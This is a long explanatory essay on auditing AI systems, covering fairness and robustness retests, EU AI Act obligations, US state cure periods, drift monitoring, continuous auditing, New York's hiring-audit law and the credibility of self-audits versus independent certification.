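The rise in accuracy from 53.88 to 68.19 per cent compares results on different images. The first figure comes from validation images in FER-2013 and CK+, the second from a new test set that also includes RAF-DB. The old model scored 51.29 per cent on FER-2013 and 60.80 per cent on CK+, so changing the mix to equal parts of each would have raised its score to about 56 per cent without any repair. The new model is probably better, given how much larger it is, but these figures don't show by how much. Autischer and colleagues have published both models, so anyone could measure the difference by running them on the same fresh images.

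They report that the new accuracy exceeds a "60% minimum threshold", but do not explain where the threshold came from. The Fraunhofer catalogue sets no minimum values, and the 2025 assessment did not use one. The old model's accuracy of 53.88 per cent would have failed the 60 per cent threshold. Without a reason or date for the figure, a reader cannot rule out that they chose it after seeing the result, which would have failed a threshold of 70 per cent.

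The fairness verdict has the same weakness. Accuracy was nearly 70 per cent for Caucasian faces, 67 per cent for Asian faces and 62 per cent for African-American faces, so the model misread African-American faces about a quarter more often than Caucasian ones. Autischer and colleagues call the largest gap, 7.85 percentage points, acceptable without stating what gap would not be. The model would pass with a limit of ten points but fail with a limit of five. FairFace also estimated the group labels, and if it put some people in the wrong group, the true gap could be larger.

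The system scored 54.89 per cent on blurred images, below the 60 per cent threshold, and above 66 per cent on every other kind of altered image. Autischer and colleagues accept this because whoever installs the webcam can keep the picture sharp. That is reasonable for a fixed camera in a gallery, as long as the instructions make a sharp picture a condition of use and somebody checks that the condition is met.

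The result for people over 70 is harder to accept. Accuracy for them was 45.61 per cent, against more than 68 per cent for every younger group. Autischer and colleagues do not state the size of the group, but it must have contained at least 57 images, the smallest number that can give this percentage (26 correct out of 57). With exactly 57 images, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 33 to 58 per cent. The estimate is rough, but even the top of that range is ten points below the results for younger people.

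Autischer and colleagues left this fault in place because they could not find more training images of older people, and because older people are not the installation's main audience. They state that anyone using the system elsewhere would have to fix it first. They could instead have made errors on older faces count more heavily in training. They are open about the problem, but in their formal verdict they call the gaps acceptable "across all tested categories", although one category has a gap of more than 22 points. A company in this position should record an open nonconformity and have someone outside the team decide whether to accept the risk. If it wants to exclude older people from the intended purpose, it should do so before the test, and then tell the galleries.

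The people who repaired the system also chose the thresholds and gave the verdict. Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from independent certification, which would provide additional validation. They also left out data protection and human control, two other dimensions they had rated as medium risk, because they ran out of time. The repaired system has therefore not passed the whole Fraunhofer catalogue.

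Autischer and colleagues point out that the assessment also has no legal effect. The AI Act treats emotion recognition as a form of biometrics, so a company selling such a system would probably need a notified body to assess it until the missing harmonised standards are published.

### The duty to act under Article 20

Autischer and colleagues repaired their system because they wanted to study the process. A company that sells its system needs another reason, and Article 20 of the AI Act gives a legal one. If a provider considers, or has reason to consider, that a high-risk system it has put on the market does not conform with the Act, it must immediately take corrective action by bringing the system into conformity, withdrawing it, disabling it or recalling it, as appropriate. This is broader than the usual meaning of corrective action, because it includes disabling a system, which stops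 the harm without removing the cause.

The provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the causes and tell the authorities. These duties will apply to hiring systems from 2 December 2027.

The words "has reason to consider" make it harder for a company to benefit from ignorance. If 40 applicants complain that the screening program marks applicants down for career gaps, the company cannot escape the duty by leaving the complaints unread. But a company that tests thoroughly will still find more faults, and so take on more duties, than a rival that does the minimum. The Act only partly offsets this. When authorities set a fine, they must consider whether the company reported the problem itself and what it did to reduce the harm, but they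 don't have to waive the fine.

### Cure periods in Texas and Colorado

Some American states offer companies more certainty. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, normally only the state's attorney general can bring a case. The attorney general must first notify the company, which then has 60 days to cure the violation, document the cure and revise its internal policies to prevent another, according to Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. Giovanni Capriglione, the legislator behind the act, told the privacy association IAPP, in *Governor Signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, that "as long as they fix the problem, they'll avoid penalties".

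A cure period encourages companies to repair faults but gives them little reason to look for any, because a company could wait for the letter and then use the 60 days. A second provision in Texas addresses this by protecting companies that discover a violation themselves, for example through testing. According to FindLaw's *Texas Business and Commerce Code*, an internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with the generative AI profile of the US standards agency NIST, or with another recognised framework for managing AI risk. A shared framework can therefore have direct legal value in Texas that capAI, for instance, does not have under the AI Act.

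However, the Texas protection covers a narrow set of duties. The act mainly prohibits intentional misuse, such as building a system in order to discriminate. A program that unintentionally marks down women with career gaps would probably not violate it, so the company would have no reason under the act to repair the program.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI act on 14 May 2026. The new act focuses on transparency and consumer rights where automated tools materially influence important decisions. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. The attorney general had already agreed not to enforce the 2024 act until after a court ruling in that case, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement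 blocked* (2026).

The Colorado legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, describes another 60-day cure period, which covers actions that the attorney general brings before 2030. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, companies get no cure period for knowing or repeated violations, or where the attorney general considers a cure impossible. The firm adds that people may be able to sue under older consumer and discrimination laws, whatever the attorney general decides.

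Because of the exception for knowing violations, a company that audits itself but doesn't act on the findings could be worse off than if it hadn't done the audit. Suppose the software company's auditors report the 11-point deduction in March, and the product manager postpones the repair until after the autumn release. If the deduction violates the act, the attorney general could use the March report to argue that the company knew, and so has no right to 60 days.

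### What happened when polluters reported themselves

Nobody yet knows how well these provisions work for AI, but the United States has long experience with a similar policy on pollution. Since 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. A fine has one part for the gravity of the violation and another that recovers the money the company saved by breaking the rules. A company that meets all the policy's conditions can avoid only the first part.

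Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, examined the cases that companies filed under the policy from 1994 to 1999. More than 90 per cent of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping, while the violations that inspectors found were typically more serious.

The structure of the fine may help to explain this. Let B be the money a company saved and G the gravity part of the fine. If the company discloses the violation, it pays B. If it keeps quiet, it pays B + G, but only if an inspector catches it. Disclosure is the cheaper choice when:

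chance of detection > B / (B + G)

For a company that failed to file a report, B might be $1,000 and G $19,000. It should disclose if it thinks the chance of detection is above 5 per cent. For a company that saved $40,000 by not maintaining a filter and faces a gravity penalty of $60,000, the threshold is 40 per cent, and few companies think detection is that likely. Disclosure is even less attractive if it forces the company to make an expensive repair it could otherwise put off. Pfaff and Sanchirico also mention uncertainty about criminal prosecution, which would matter most for serious violations.

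The same reasoning would apply to leniency for AI companies. A company might readily report that it failed to update a document, but be much slower to report that its best-selling program discriminates, because the repair could cost it a year of sales.

Companies that disclosed their own violations seem to have improved. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) found that facilities that committed to police themselves went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, on average, and that regulators reduced their scrutiny of these facilities. The 2011 version of the study reports that companies that disclosed violations and made this commitment improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, so the reduced scrutiny appeared justified.

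Toffel and Short's 2008 paper found strong evidence of these effects at facilities with clean records, but none at facilities with a history of problems. Companies chose whether to take part, so some of the difference may come from the kind of company that volunteers. An AI regulator that copied the policy would be wise to keep inspecting companies with poor records, even after they promise to police themselves.

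### Written findings as evidence in court

Companies may reasonably hesitate to audit themselves because a written finding could later help someone sue them. An applicant's lawyer could use a March report that describes the 11-point deduction, especially if the company recorded no response in the following six months.

American companies raised the same objection to environmental audits. The EPA offered lower penalties but refused to grant audit reports the privilege that would have kept them out of court. Many states went further. Pfaff and Sanchirico list at least 20, including Texas and Colorado, that passed their own environmental audit laws from 1994 onwards. Those laws do not cover audits of hiring software.

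If a company can keep all its findings out of court, an applicant whom the program wrongly rejected may be unable to prove it, and the company has less reason to fix the program quickly. The main argument for the EPA's approach over a general privilege is that it avoids much of this problem by protecting only companies that disclose and fix a violation.

A company would also gain less than it might expect from having no report. The program's logs would still exist, and a statistician working for the applicant could calculate the deduction from them. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, so an absence of findings could suggest that the company had neglected this duty. A report from March would look much less damaging alongside a record that the company contained the fault within a week and retested a repaired version in May.

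Some companies have their lawyers commission the audit. In the United States, this can protect requests for legal advice and the advice itself from disclosure, but generally not the underlying facts, such as the scores for the 200 pairs of CVs. A sensible division is for auditors to record what they tested and found, and for lawyers to write separately about whether it breaks the law. Auditors should avoid phrases such as "this is clearly illegal", because they are seldom qualified to make that judgement and a court may read it years later. They should still report the 11 points, because the engineers need that figure to repair the program.

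## How long a result stays valid

If the repaired screening program passes its retest in May, the software company knows that the program met its criteria in May. Whether it still meets them in November depends on what has changed since. The result covers one version of the program, one intended purpose and one set of operating conditions. For example, it might cover version 4.3, used to rank applications for hourly paid supermarket jobs, with recruiters reading each application before rejecting it. The audit report should state the version, purpose and conditions, because otherwise nobody can tell when the result no longer applies.

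A result can stop applying when the system, its environment or the way people use it changes. The monitoring that the AI Act requires after sale can provide evidence that an earlier result still holds, but no single measure detects every kind of change.

| What changes | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The system | A supplier replaces the language model inside the program | Different scores for the same 500 applications |
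| The world | An advertising campaign attracts many school leavers | A shift in applicants' experience |
| The use | Recruiters stop opening low-ranked applications | Logs of which applications they open |

A system's environment includes other software. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another supplier's system uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. If the first supplier recalibrates its system, the estimates may improve for elderly patients, but the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. A supplier that monitors only its own product could easily miss this.

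### When a change requires a new assessment

Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the system stays with its current deployer. The European Commission's *Article 43* page has this text but does not yet include the 2026 amendments to the article. Schnurr explains that a change made after the system goes on the market is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose.

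A change may affect compliance even if it doesn't involve the model. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives the example of a new operating system. A deployer that substantially modifies a system becomes the provider of the modified system and has to assess it. Schnurr thinks this would probably happen if a retailer took a system assessed for ranking job applicants, fed it performance reviews to choose employees for promotion, and added a feature that analyses video recordings.

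Changes that the provider planned for don't require a new assessment. Article 43(4) makes this explicit for systems that continue to learn after sale, provided that the technical documentation describes the changes. A provider that plans for many changes has more to test at the start but can make them later without reassessment. Writing only "the model may be retrained" in the plan should not be enough, because it doesn't specify the changes in advance.

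Suppose the software company retrains the program every quarter on the past year's applications. If the initial assessment specified the data, the schedule and the tests that each new version must pass, a version that passes them stays within the plan, but one whose shortlisting ratio drops to 0.7 does not. If the assessment never mentioned retraining, the company has to test each new version to find out whether the change has affected compliance.

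A new system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before each task, can matter more than retraining. If the company adds an instruction to write explanations in plain language, the ranking should stay the same, and the company can check this by rerunning the same 500 applications. An instruction to prefer applicants who can start this week is riskier, because the program may mark down people who have to arrange childcare. An instruction to identify future managers as well would change the program's intended purpose. The supermarket chain can cause similar problems without editing the prompt, by changing the scoring weights or the shortlist cut-off in the program's settings. The company can prepare by testing the most extreme settings it lets the chain choose.

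A supplier's unannounced update is harder to deal with, because the company may not know that anything has changed. Schnurr points out that the Act contains little on how companies in a supply chain should notify each other of modifications. A new language model might raise the program's agreement with experienced recruiters from 91 to 94 per cent while cutting the shortlisting ratio from 0.9 to 0.7. The program would be more accurate overall but would fail its fairness criterion, and the company would still be responsible for it. The company should use a fixed version of the model if the supplier offers one, and otherwise rerun its test applications every night.

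Now suppose the company has turned the program into an agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps by operating other software, and has assessed it with access to CVs and job descriptions only. If the company then adds a web search tool, the agent could find out an applicant's age or religion from social media, a risk the assessment doesn't cover. Adding the tool is very likely a substantial modification unless the company planned for it. Adding a calendar tool that books interviews with people a recruiter has already chosen probably isn't. But if the agent can also send rejections by itself, it bypasses the recruiter, and the company has to reassess human oversight.

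Small updates can add up. If each of ten updates lowers the shortlisting ratio by 0.015, the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.75, but a test on 3,000 applications will probably miss every individual drop. The company should therefore compare each new version with both the previous version and the one it originally assessed.

Schnurr suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider periodic reassessment of accumulated updates, but otherwise wants routine updates to stay outside the rules so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. The concern is reasonable, since a company that fears a new assessment may leave a known fault in place. The position also suits technology companies. The paper's series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, although Schnurr alone is responsible for the conclusions.

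A new assessment may be less work than companies fear, because the Commission's Blue Guide does not require a provider to repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect. Article 96 requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification, but these were still in preparation in June 2026. Until they appear, companies have to decide doubtful cases themselves and should record their reasons.

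### From a drift alarm to a new audit

Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives or in how well it performs. It can make an audit result out of date even if nobody modifies the system, so a company needs a plan for detecting it.

Suppose the software company monitors how much retail experience applicants have. Each month it compares them with the 3,000 applicants in the audit, using the population stability index (PSI), a common measure of how far two distributions differ. If aᵢ is the share of audit applicants in each category and mᵢ is this month's share, the formula is:

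PSI = Σ (mᵢ − aᵢ) ln(mᵢ / aᵢ)

The index is zero when the shares are identical. The company decides in advance that an index above 0.20 will trigger an alarm. In September the index is 0.02. In October the chain advertises for school leavers, and the mix of applicants changes.

| Retail experience | Audit | October | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| Under two years | 30% | 30% | 0 |
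| Two to five years | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| Over five years | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |

The contributions add up to about 0.25, which triggers the alarm. With about 4,000 applications in the month, random variation would typically produce an index of only about 0.002, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The alarm shows that the applicants have changed, but the program may still treat them fairly. Under its plan, the company must therefore repeat the fairness test on the October applications within two weeks. The program shortlists 600 of 2,000 men (30 per cent) and 500 of 2,000 women with comparable qualifications (25 per cent). The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.83, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.75 to 0.92. The company's criterion requires the lower end of the interval to be at least 0.8, so the program fails the test.

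The company then suspends its declaration and starts a new audit. The auditors should mainly examine why the program now favours men more, and whether its measure of "comparable qualifications" makes sense for people who have never had a job. They do not need to repeat the tests with hidden text, because the program has not changed. If the lower end had stayed above 0.8, the company could have recorded the alarm and kept the original result.

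The company also has to track the shortlisting ratio directly, since it could fall while applicants' experience stays the same. But frequent tests, like tests of many groups, produce false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the months are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 46 per cent. People start to ignore alarms that are usually false, so the first response should take little effort, such as a second test on fresh applications.

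### Continuous auditing, step by step

Continuous auditing extends this kind of monitoring to every requirement that software can check. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published a specification for it in January. Fraunhofer FOKUS, which helped write the specification, describes it in *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* as the first that enables companies to track legal requirements for AI continuously and automatically.

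ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) includes the example of an assistant that summarises customers' support requests and might leak their personal data. The process has five steps:

1. **Scoping.** The provider collects the requirements that apply to the system. If they conflict, law takes priority over harmonised standards, which take priority over industry practice and company policy. For the assistant, one requirement is that no readable personal data may appear in its answers or logs.
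2. **Turning requirements into measurements.** The provider identifies the risks behind each requirement, then chooses a metric, a threshold and a method of measurement. Here the metric is the share of outputs and log entries in which a scan detects personal data, and the limit is 0.5 per cent.
3. **Collecting evidence.** Software scans the logs and a sample of the outputs, and keeps the results for 180 days.
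4. **Assessing the results.** The software compares each result with its threshold and reports whether the system conforms. An assessment cycle can start on a schedule, when a new version goes live, or after an event such as drift. The assistant has a check every week and at every new release. Its result is 0.3 per cent, a pass.
5. **Following up.** If a result misses its threshold, the provider revokes or adjusts the system's conformity status and plans a repair. The next cycle tests whether the repair worked.

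ETSI assigns these tasks to two roles. The auditee, normally the provider, defines the requirements and measurements and runs the software. The auditing party reviews the evidence and determines whether the system conforms. In a self-assessment, one organisation has both roles. ETSI requires the auditing party to be independent and objective but does not specify how a company should separate the people involved. The AI Act's internal control procedure leaves much the same gap.

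An outside assessor can also use the reports, and a certification body can base a certificate on them after its own audit. ETSI envisages a "living certificate": the certification body's software would read the evidence continuously and could renew or revoke the certificate automatically. The provider would be liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for deciding correctly. A provider's software could also check the conformity status of a supplier's component. If the supplier took part, this might help the software company notice a change in its language model.

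ETSI presents the method as a way to meet the aims of the AI Act but acknowledges that the Act does not require it. The specification is also not a harmonised standard, so a company that follows it gains no presumption of conformity. Its examples, which concern fictional companies, explain the process clearly but provide no evidence that it finds more faults than periodic audits or finds them sooner.

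### Agents that exist for seconds

Agents make periodic audits harder, because a company can start hundreds of them in a day and each may exist for only seconds. Lupo and colleagues designed their Trustworthy AI Posture framework for this situation. They screened about 19,000 publications, selected 13 frameworks and scored each from 0 to 5 on governance, operations and audit. To score 4, a framework must specify reusable rules, continuous evidence and automatic verification.

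None of the 13 reached that level in all three areas. Frameworks such as capAI and SMACTR typically scored 2 for audit because they define the steps, but only 1 or 2 for operations. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework scored 0 for audit because it has no method for reaching a verdict. Some technical proposals, which use tools such as blockchain ledgers to record evidence, reached 3 or 4 for operations but generally scored 0 for governance because they do not define acceptable performance. These scores measure how well a framework suits continuous automation, so a framework with a low score may still be useful for a system that changes twice a year.

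The idea behind the new framework comes from cybersecurity, where companies increasingly monitor whether their protections work instead of relying on occasional checks. An auditor breaks a claim, such as "our agents protect customers' privacy", into specific objectives and links each to a source of evidence and a threshold. Software can then run the tests alongside each agent. The results combine into a pass or fail for the claim, and then into profiles of a system, a company and eventually a group of companies.

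Lupo and colleagues compare this to a supermarket bill, which reduces many items to one total. A shop can add up the items because each has a price in the same currency, but failures such as a privacy leak and an unfair rejection have no common unit, so people still have to decide how to combine them.

The framework has had little testing. Lupo and colleagues scored it on their own benchmark. They also applied it to one of the Australian government's AI guardrails, for an organisation using Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show how a policy requirement leads to evidence and a verdict. Neither exercise measured whether the framework catches faults that a periodic audit would miss. For now, a company could audit the model, instructions, tools and permissions that its short-lived agents all start with, and check a random sample of their logs.

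### Objections to continuous auditing

One objection is that continuous auditing favours whatever is easy to measure. ETSI accepts a requirement into the process only if the provider can derive metrics from it and audit it continuously. Software can count how many low-ranked applications recruiters open, but it can't measure how carefully they read them. A company using the method should therefore list the criteria it cannot automate and set a date for people to check each one.

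Even a precise measurement may not show whether a system performs well. In ETSI's other example, a program forecasts demand for an online retailer, and its provider uses the PSI to compare current data with the training data. The index reaches 0.27, above the limit of 0.20, and the program loses its conformity status. The provider plans to retrain it on recent data within about a week. Retraining will make the training data more like the current data, so the index will probably fall even if the forecasts get no better. The provider would also have to measure the forecasting errors.

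Companies can also game the thresholds. ETSI requires providers to justify their thresholds by the system's intended use and has stakeholders approve the specification. But once a provider accepts a risk, the assessment no longer covers it. In the personal data example, the engineers consider a rate below 0.5 per cent acceptable, partly because scanners make mistakes. If the assistant wrote 200,000 summaries a year, nearly 1,000 could contain personal data without breaching the limit.

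A team that sees its score every day can also learn to stay just inside the limit, much as auditors' pollution readings in Gujarat clustered just below the legal maximum. The company could make this harder by requiring someone outside the team to approve every change to a threshold, and by keeping some tests secret from the developers.

The most serious objection is that comparing numbers with thresholds cannot replace judgement. In the drift example, software can detect that 0.25 is more than 0.20, but someone has to decide whether 0.20 was a sensible limit and whether the audit's conclusions should extend to school leavers. If a store started using the program to choose managers, the program might still pass every measurement and keep its conformity status while doing a job nobody had assessed. People therefore still need to audit the program regularly, perhaps once a year, and after an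 unplanned change or a confirmed alarm. They should first ask whether the company is still measuring the right things.

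## What an outsider can conclude from a self-audit

Suppose the software company audits version 4.3 of its screening program and tells the supermarket chain that the program passed. The chain saw none of the work, so it has to decide how much to believe the result. Credibility here means how much a reported pass should change an outsider's belief that a system meets its criteria.

An audit can be useful to a company even if it isn't credible to outsiders. The auditors who discovered the 11-point deduction for career gaps gave the engineers a fault to repair, and that made the audit worth doing even if no customer heard about it. But a customer who is told only that the system passed cannot tell whether the audit was careful.

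### The arithmetic of a reported pass

In a hypothetical group of 200 hiring programs, 100 conform to the criteria and 100 do not. Each maker audits its own program. The audits pass 95 of the conforming programs, but also 60 of the others, because the auditors overlook or excuse faults. Of the 155 programs that pass, 95 conform, so an outsider who learns that a program passed can put the probability that it conforms at about 61 per cent. Without the audit result, the probability was 50 per cent, so the outsider has learned very little.

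The makers have learned much more. Their auditors exposed 40 nonconforming programs, which the engineers can now repair.

If the auditors had passed only 20 of the nonconforming programs, a pass would raise the probability of conformity to 95/115, or about 83 per cent. Reducing false alarms would help much less. If the auditors had passed all 100 conforming programs but still passed 60 of the others, a pass would raise the probability only to 62.5 per cent.

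The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of conforming systems ÷ pass rate of nonconforming systems)

A pass in the weaker audit multiplies the odds that the program conforms by about 1.6, and a pass in the stronger one multiplies them by 4.75. The resulting probability also depends on what the outsider believed beforehand. If only one program in ten conformed, a pass would raise the probability from 10 to 15 per cent in the weaker audit and to 35 per cent in the stronger one. The chain should therefore be harder to convince if it knows that most hiring programs have the fault.

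A reported failure is far more informative than a pass. In the weaker audit, 45 programs fail and only five of them conform, so the probability of conformity drops from 50 to 11 per cent. But companies have little reason to announce failures, and they can repeat an audit. Suppose a company commissions three audits, each with a 60 per cent chance of passing a nonconforming program, and publishes only a pass. If the results are independent, about 94 of the 100 nonconforming programs will get at least one pass, as will nearly all the conforming ones. A published pass then raises the probability of conformity only from 50 to 52 per cent.

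### What reduces false passes

The safeguards that make a self-audit sound also make it more credible, because each prevents some false passes. Suppose the 60 false passes had four causes. In 20 cases, the company chose a lenient threshold after seeing the results. In 10, the auditor noticed the fault but did not dare to report it. In another 10, the auditor read the company's test reports without running any tests. In the other 20, the program had a fault that nobody thought to look for.

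| Safeguards in place | False passes per 100 nonconforming programs | Probability of conformity after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 61% |
| Criteria fixed in advance | 40 | 70% |
| Fixed criteria and an independent judge | 30 | 76% |
| Fixed criteria, an independent judge and new tests | 20 | 83% |

The numbers are invented, and the causes would differ between companies. A company could estimate its own false-pass rate by having an outsider plant faults in copies of its program, without telling the auditors which copies are faulty. If the auditors pass six out of 20 faulty copies, the rate is roughly 30 per cent for faults of that kind. The supermarket chain would learn more from that figure than from another declaration.

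Disclosure mainly lets the chain see which safeguards were in place. Publishing a report doesn't make the auditors any better at their work, though it may make them more careful. If half the companies have no safeguards and half have all three, and the chain cannot tell them apart, it has to assume an average of 40 false passes and treat every pass as 70 per cent reliable. It then gives the companies with safeguards too little credit and the others too much.

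### What New York employers published

New York City has some of the clearest evidence on what happens when companies control which results outsiders see. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion in the city have had to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor, so these are not self-audits, but the employer decides whether the law covers its tool.

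The decision leaves plenty of room for interpretation. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the supermarket chain weighted the screening program's score at 49 per cent and an interview at 51 per cent, it could argue that it needs no audit, although a rival using the same program with the weights reversed would need one.

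For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for the required documents in the autumn of 2023. They searched as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices to applicants. Of the 267 with vacancies in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

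An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer complied with the law, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The employer may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is not covered, or may have hidden the report in an obscure part of its website. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 ratios between groups' selection or scoring rates fell below 0.8, the threshold for concern under the four-fifths rule. Yet people in the auditing industry told researchers in a companion study that many, if not most, tools on the market violate that rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the students began their search, one employer removed a report with ratios below 0.8 in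 two categories, though nobody outside the organisation knows why.

Selective publication could produce this pattern even if every auditor was honest. Suppose half of 100 audited tools have a ratio below 0.8. If all 50 employers with good results publish them, but only one of the other 50 does, then 50 of the 51 published reports will look good. Each report may be accurate, and an applicant can still learn something from it about that employer, but it would be a mistake to conclude that hiring tools in general are fair.

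The law gives employers a reason not to publish bad results. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and still comply, but publishing it may help an applicant sue for discrimination. The penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation. Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost much more.

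Even a good report covers only part of what an applicant might want to know. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) studied all 44 audit reports they could find by early November 2024. They note that critics, including auditors who had conducted these audits, argue that the audits do not evaluate hiring tools as a whole. The law requires tests for race and gender bias, so an auditor need not check whether a program marks applicants down for career gaps or selects good workers.

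The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies' published audits and identified one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's helpline, which misdirected 75 per cent of them.

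The newsletter *Addressing Housing Discrimination Complaints* (Office of the New York State Comptroller, 2025) adds that the department had particular trouble where employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants also know least about these employers. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations and now has more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement, with algorithmic decisions among the targets.

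### Self-declared and certified products

Consumer goods offer another comparison, because some manufacturers declare their own products safe and others pay a certifier. A trade association of certifiers that compared the two groups of products would have an interest in finding more faults in the self-declared ones, because its members sell certification.

Even an impartial researcher could misread such a comparison. Suppose inspectors find dangerous faults in 15 per cent of self-declared kettles and 2 per cent of certified ones. Some of the difference may arise because careful manufacturers, whose kettles would have been safer anyway, are more willing to pay for certification. A fairer test would assign certification at random, or at least compare products of similar price from similar manufacturers. Someone without a stake in certification should also choose the samples and define a dangerous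 fault before the tests begin.

If certified kettles are safer, the certificate helps a buyer choose a safer one, even if the certifier did nothing to improve it. But a legislator deciding whether to require certification needs to know how much it would improve the kettles of manufacturers who would not have sought it voluntarily.

### The case for independent certification

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies cannot earn public trust by vouching for themselves, however good their internal work. The argument rests partly on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad and so discount every seller's claims.

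Suppose the supermarket chain would pay €10,000 for a screening program it knew was fair and €4,000 for one it knew was unfair. If half the programs are fair and the chain cannot tell which, it will pay about €7,000. A company that spends €8,000 to make a fair program will lose money at that price and may leave the market. Once buyers realise that only unfair programs remain, the price falls to €4,000. A reliable certificate would let the maker of a fair program charge €10,000.

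Voluntary disclosure may not solve the problem. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that publishes its system's weaknesses gives useful material to regulators, competitors and people who might sue it, a risk it could avoid by publishing little. It may also gain little trust in return, because outsiders cannot verify what it published. New York's missing reports are consistent with this argument.

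Investors may want to reward good practice but be unable to recognise it. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. Only 27 per cent felt their firm had expertise in the subject, and 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

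Companies can also disband their internal teams. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team and Microsoft closed its Ethics & Society division. A customer who relied on such a team's judgement would have to start again, whereas an outside certifier would still be there.

One proposal is a certificate with several tiers. For the lowest tier, an independent body would verify evidence that many responsible companies already have, such as test results, monitoring logs and incident records. Higher tiers would require evidence that the system benefits people in actual use. The same study compared ten existing instruments, including the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, and found that none required such evidence. Only one, a Swiss scheme called the Digital Trust Label, scored well as a signal that buyers could recognise.

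The proposal's precedent for adoption is SOC 2, a voluntary auditing standard for how service companies protect customers' data. It became close to compulsory because large customers refused to buy from suppliers without it. AI certification could spread in the same way, but that would show that customers want the certificate, not that it separates good systems from bad ones. The proposal still needs a test of how often certifiers would pass a faulty system.

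The demand for evidence of benefit is also open to question. A certificate that a screening program treats applicants fairly covers one relatively definite question. It is much harder to establish whether the program improves hiring for everyone it affects, and people may reasonably disagree about what counts as an improvement. Combining the two questions in a single tier could make the certificate less clear to the supermarket chain.

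### Levels of assurance

Outside auditors can also do superficial work, so a buyer needs to know how deeply they looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier AI developers. The levels differ in how much the auditors must take on trust.

- **Level 1** corresponds to the best current practice in AI. Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system.
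- **Level 2** gives auditors more non-public information and reduces their dependence on the company's statements. They also examine risks across the whole company.
- **Level 3** requires auditors to take still less for granted. Neither the technology nor the organisational arrangements for it yet exist.
- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

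Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Stating the level would help an outsider judge which errors could have led to a pass. For example, a level 1 audit might miss a failed test if the company left it out of the records it gave its auditors. Even a careful level 2 audit could not rule out an elaborate deception.

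The levels concern third-party audits, but a company could describe a self-audit similarly. The software company might report that its auditors reran the fairness tests themselves but accepted the language-model supplier's account of its training data. The chain would then know which part of the result depends on the supplier's unverified account.

Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test or certify technology, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They know how this work is done, but their employers could benefit from more demand for outside audits. Other contributors come from universities and research institutes.

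### Cost, scarce auditors and conflicts of interest

Cost is the most obvious objection to certification. The European Commission's estimate of around €20,000 per system would be trivial for a large developer but not for a firm of ten people. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that the lowest tier would reuse existing evidence. That helps companies that already keep good records, which are the least likely to need outside pressure. The ten-person firm would probably have to create the records first.

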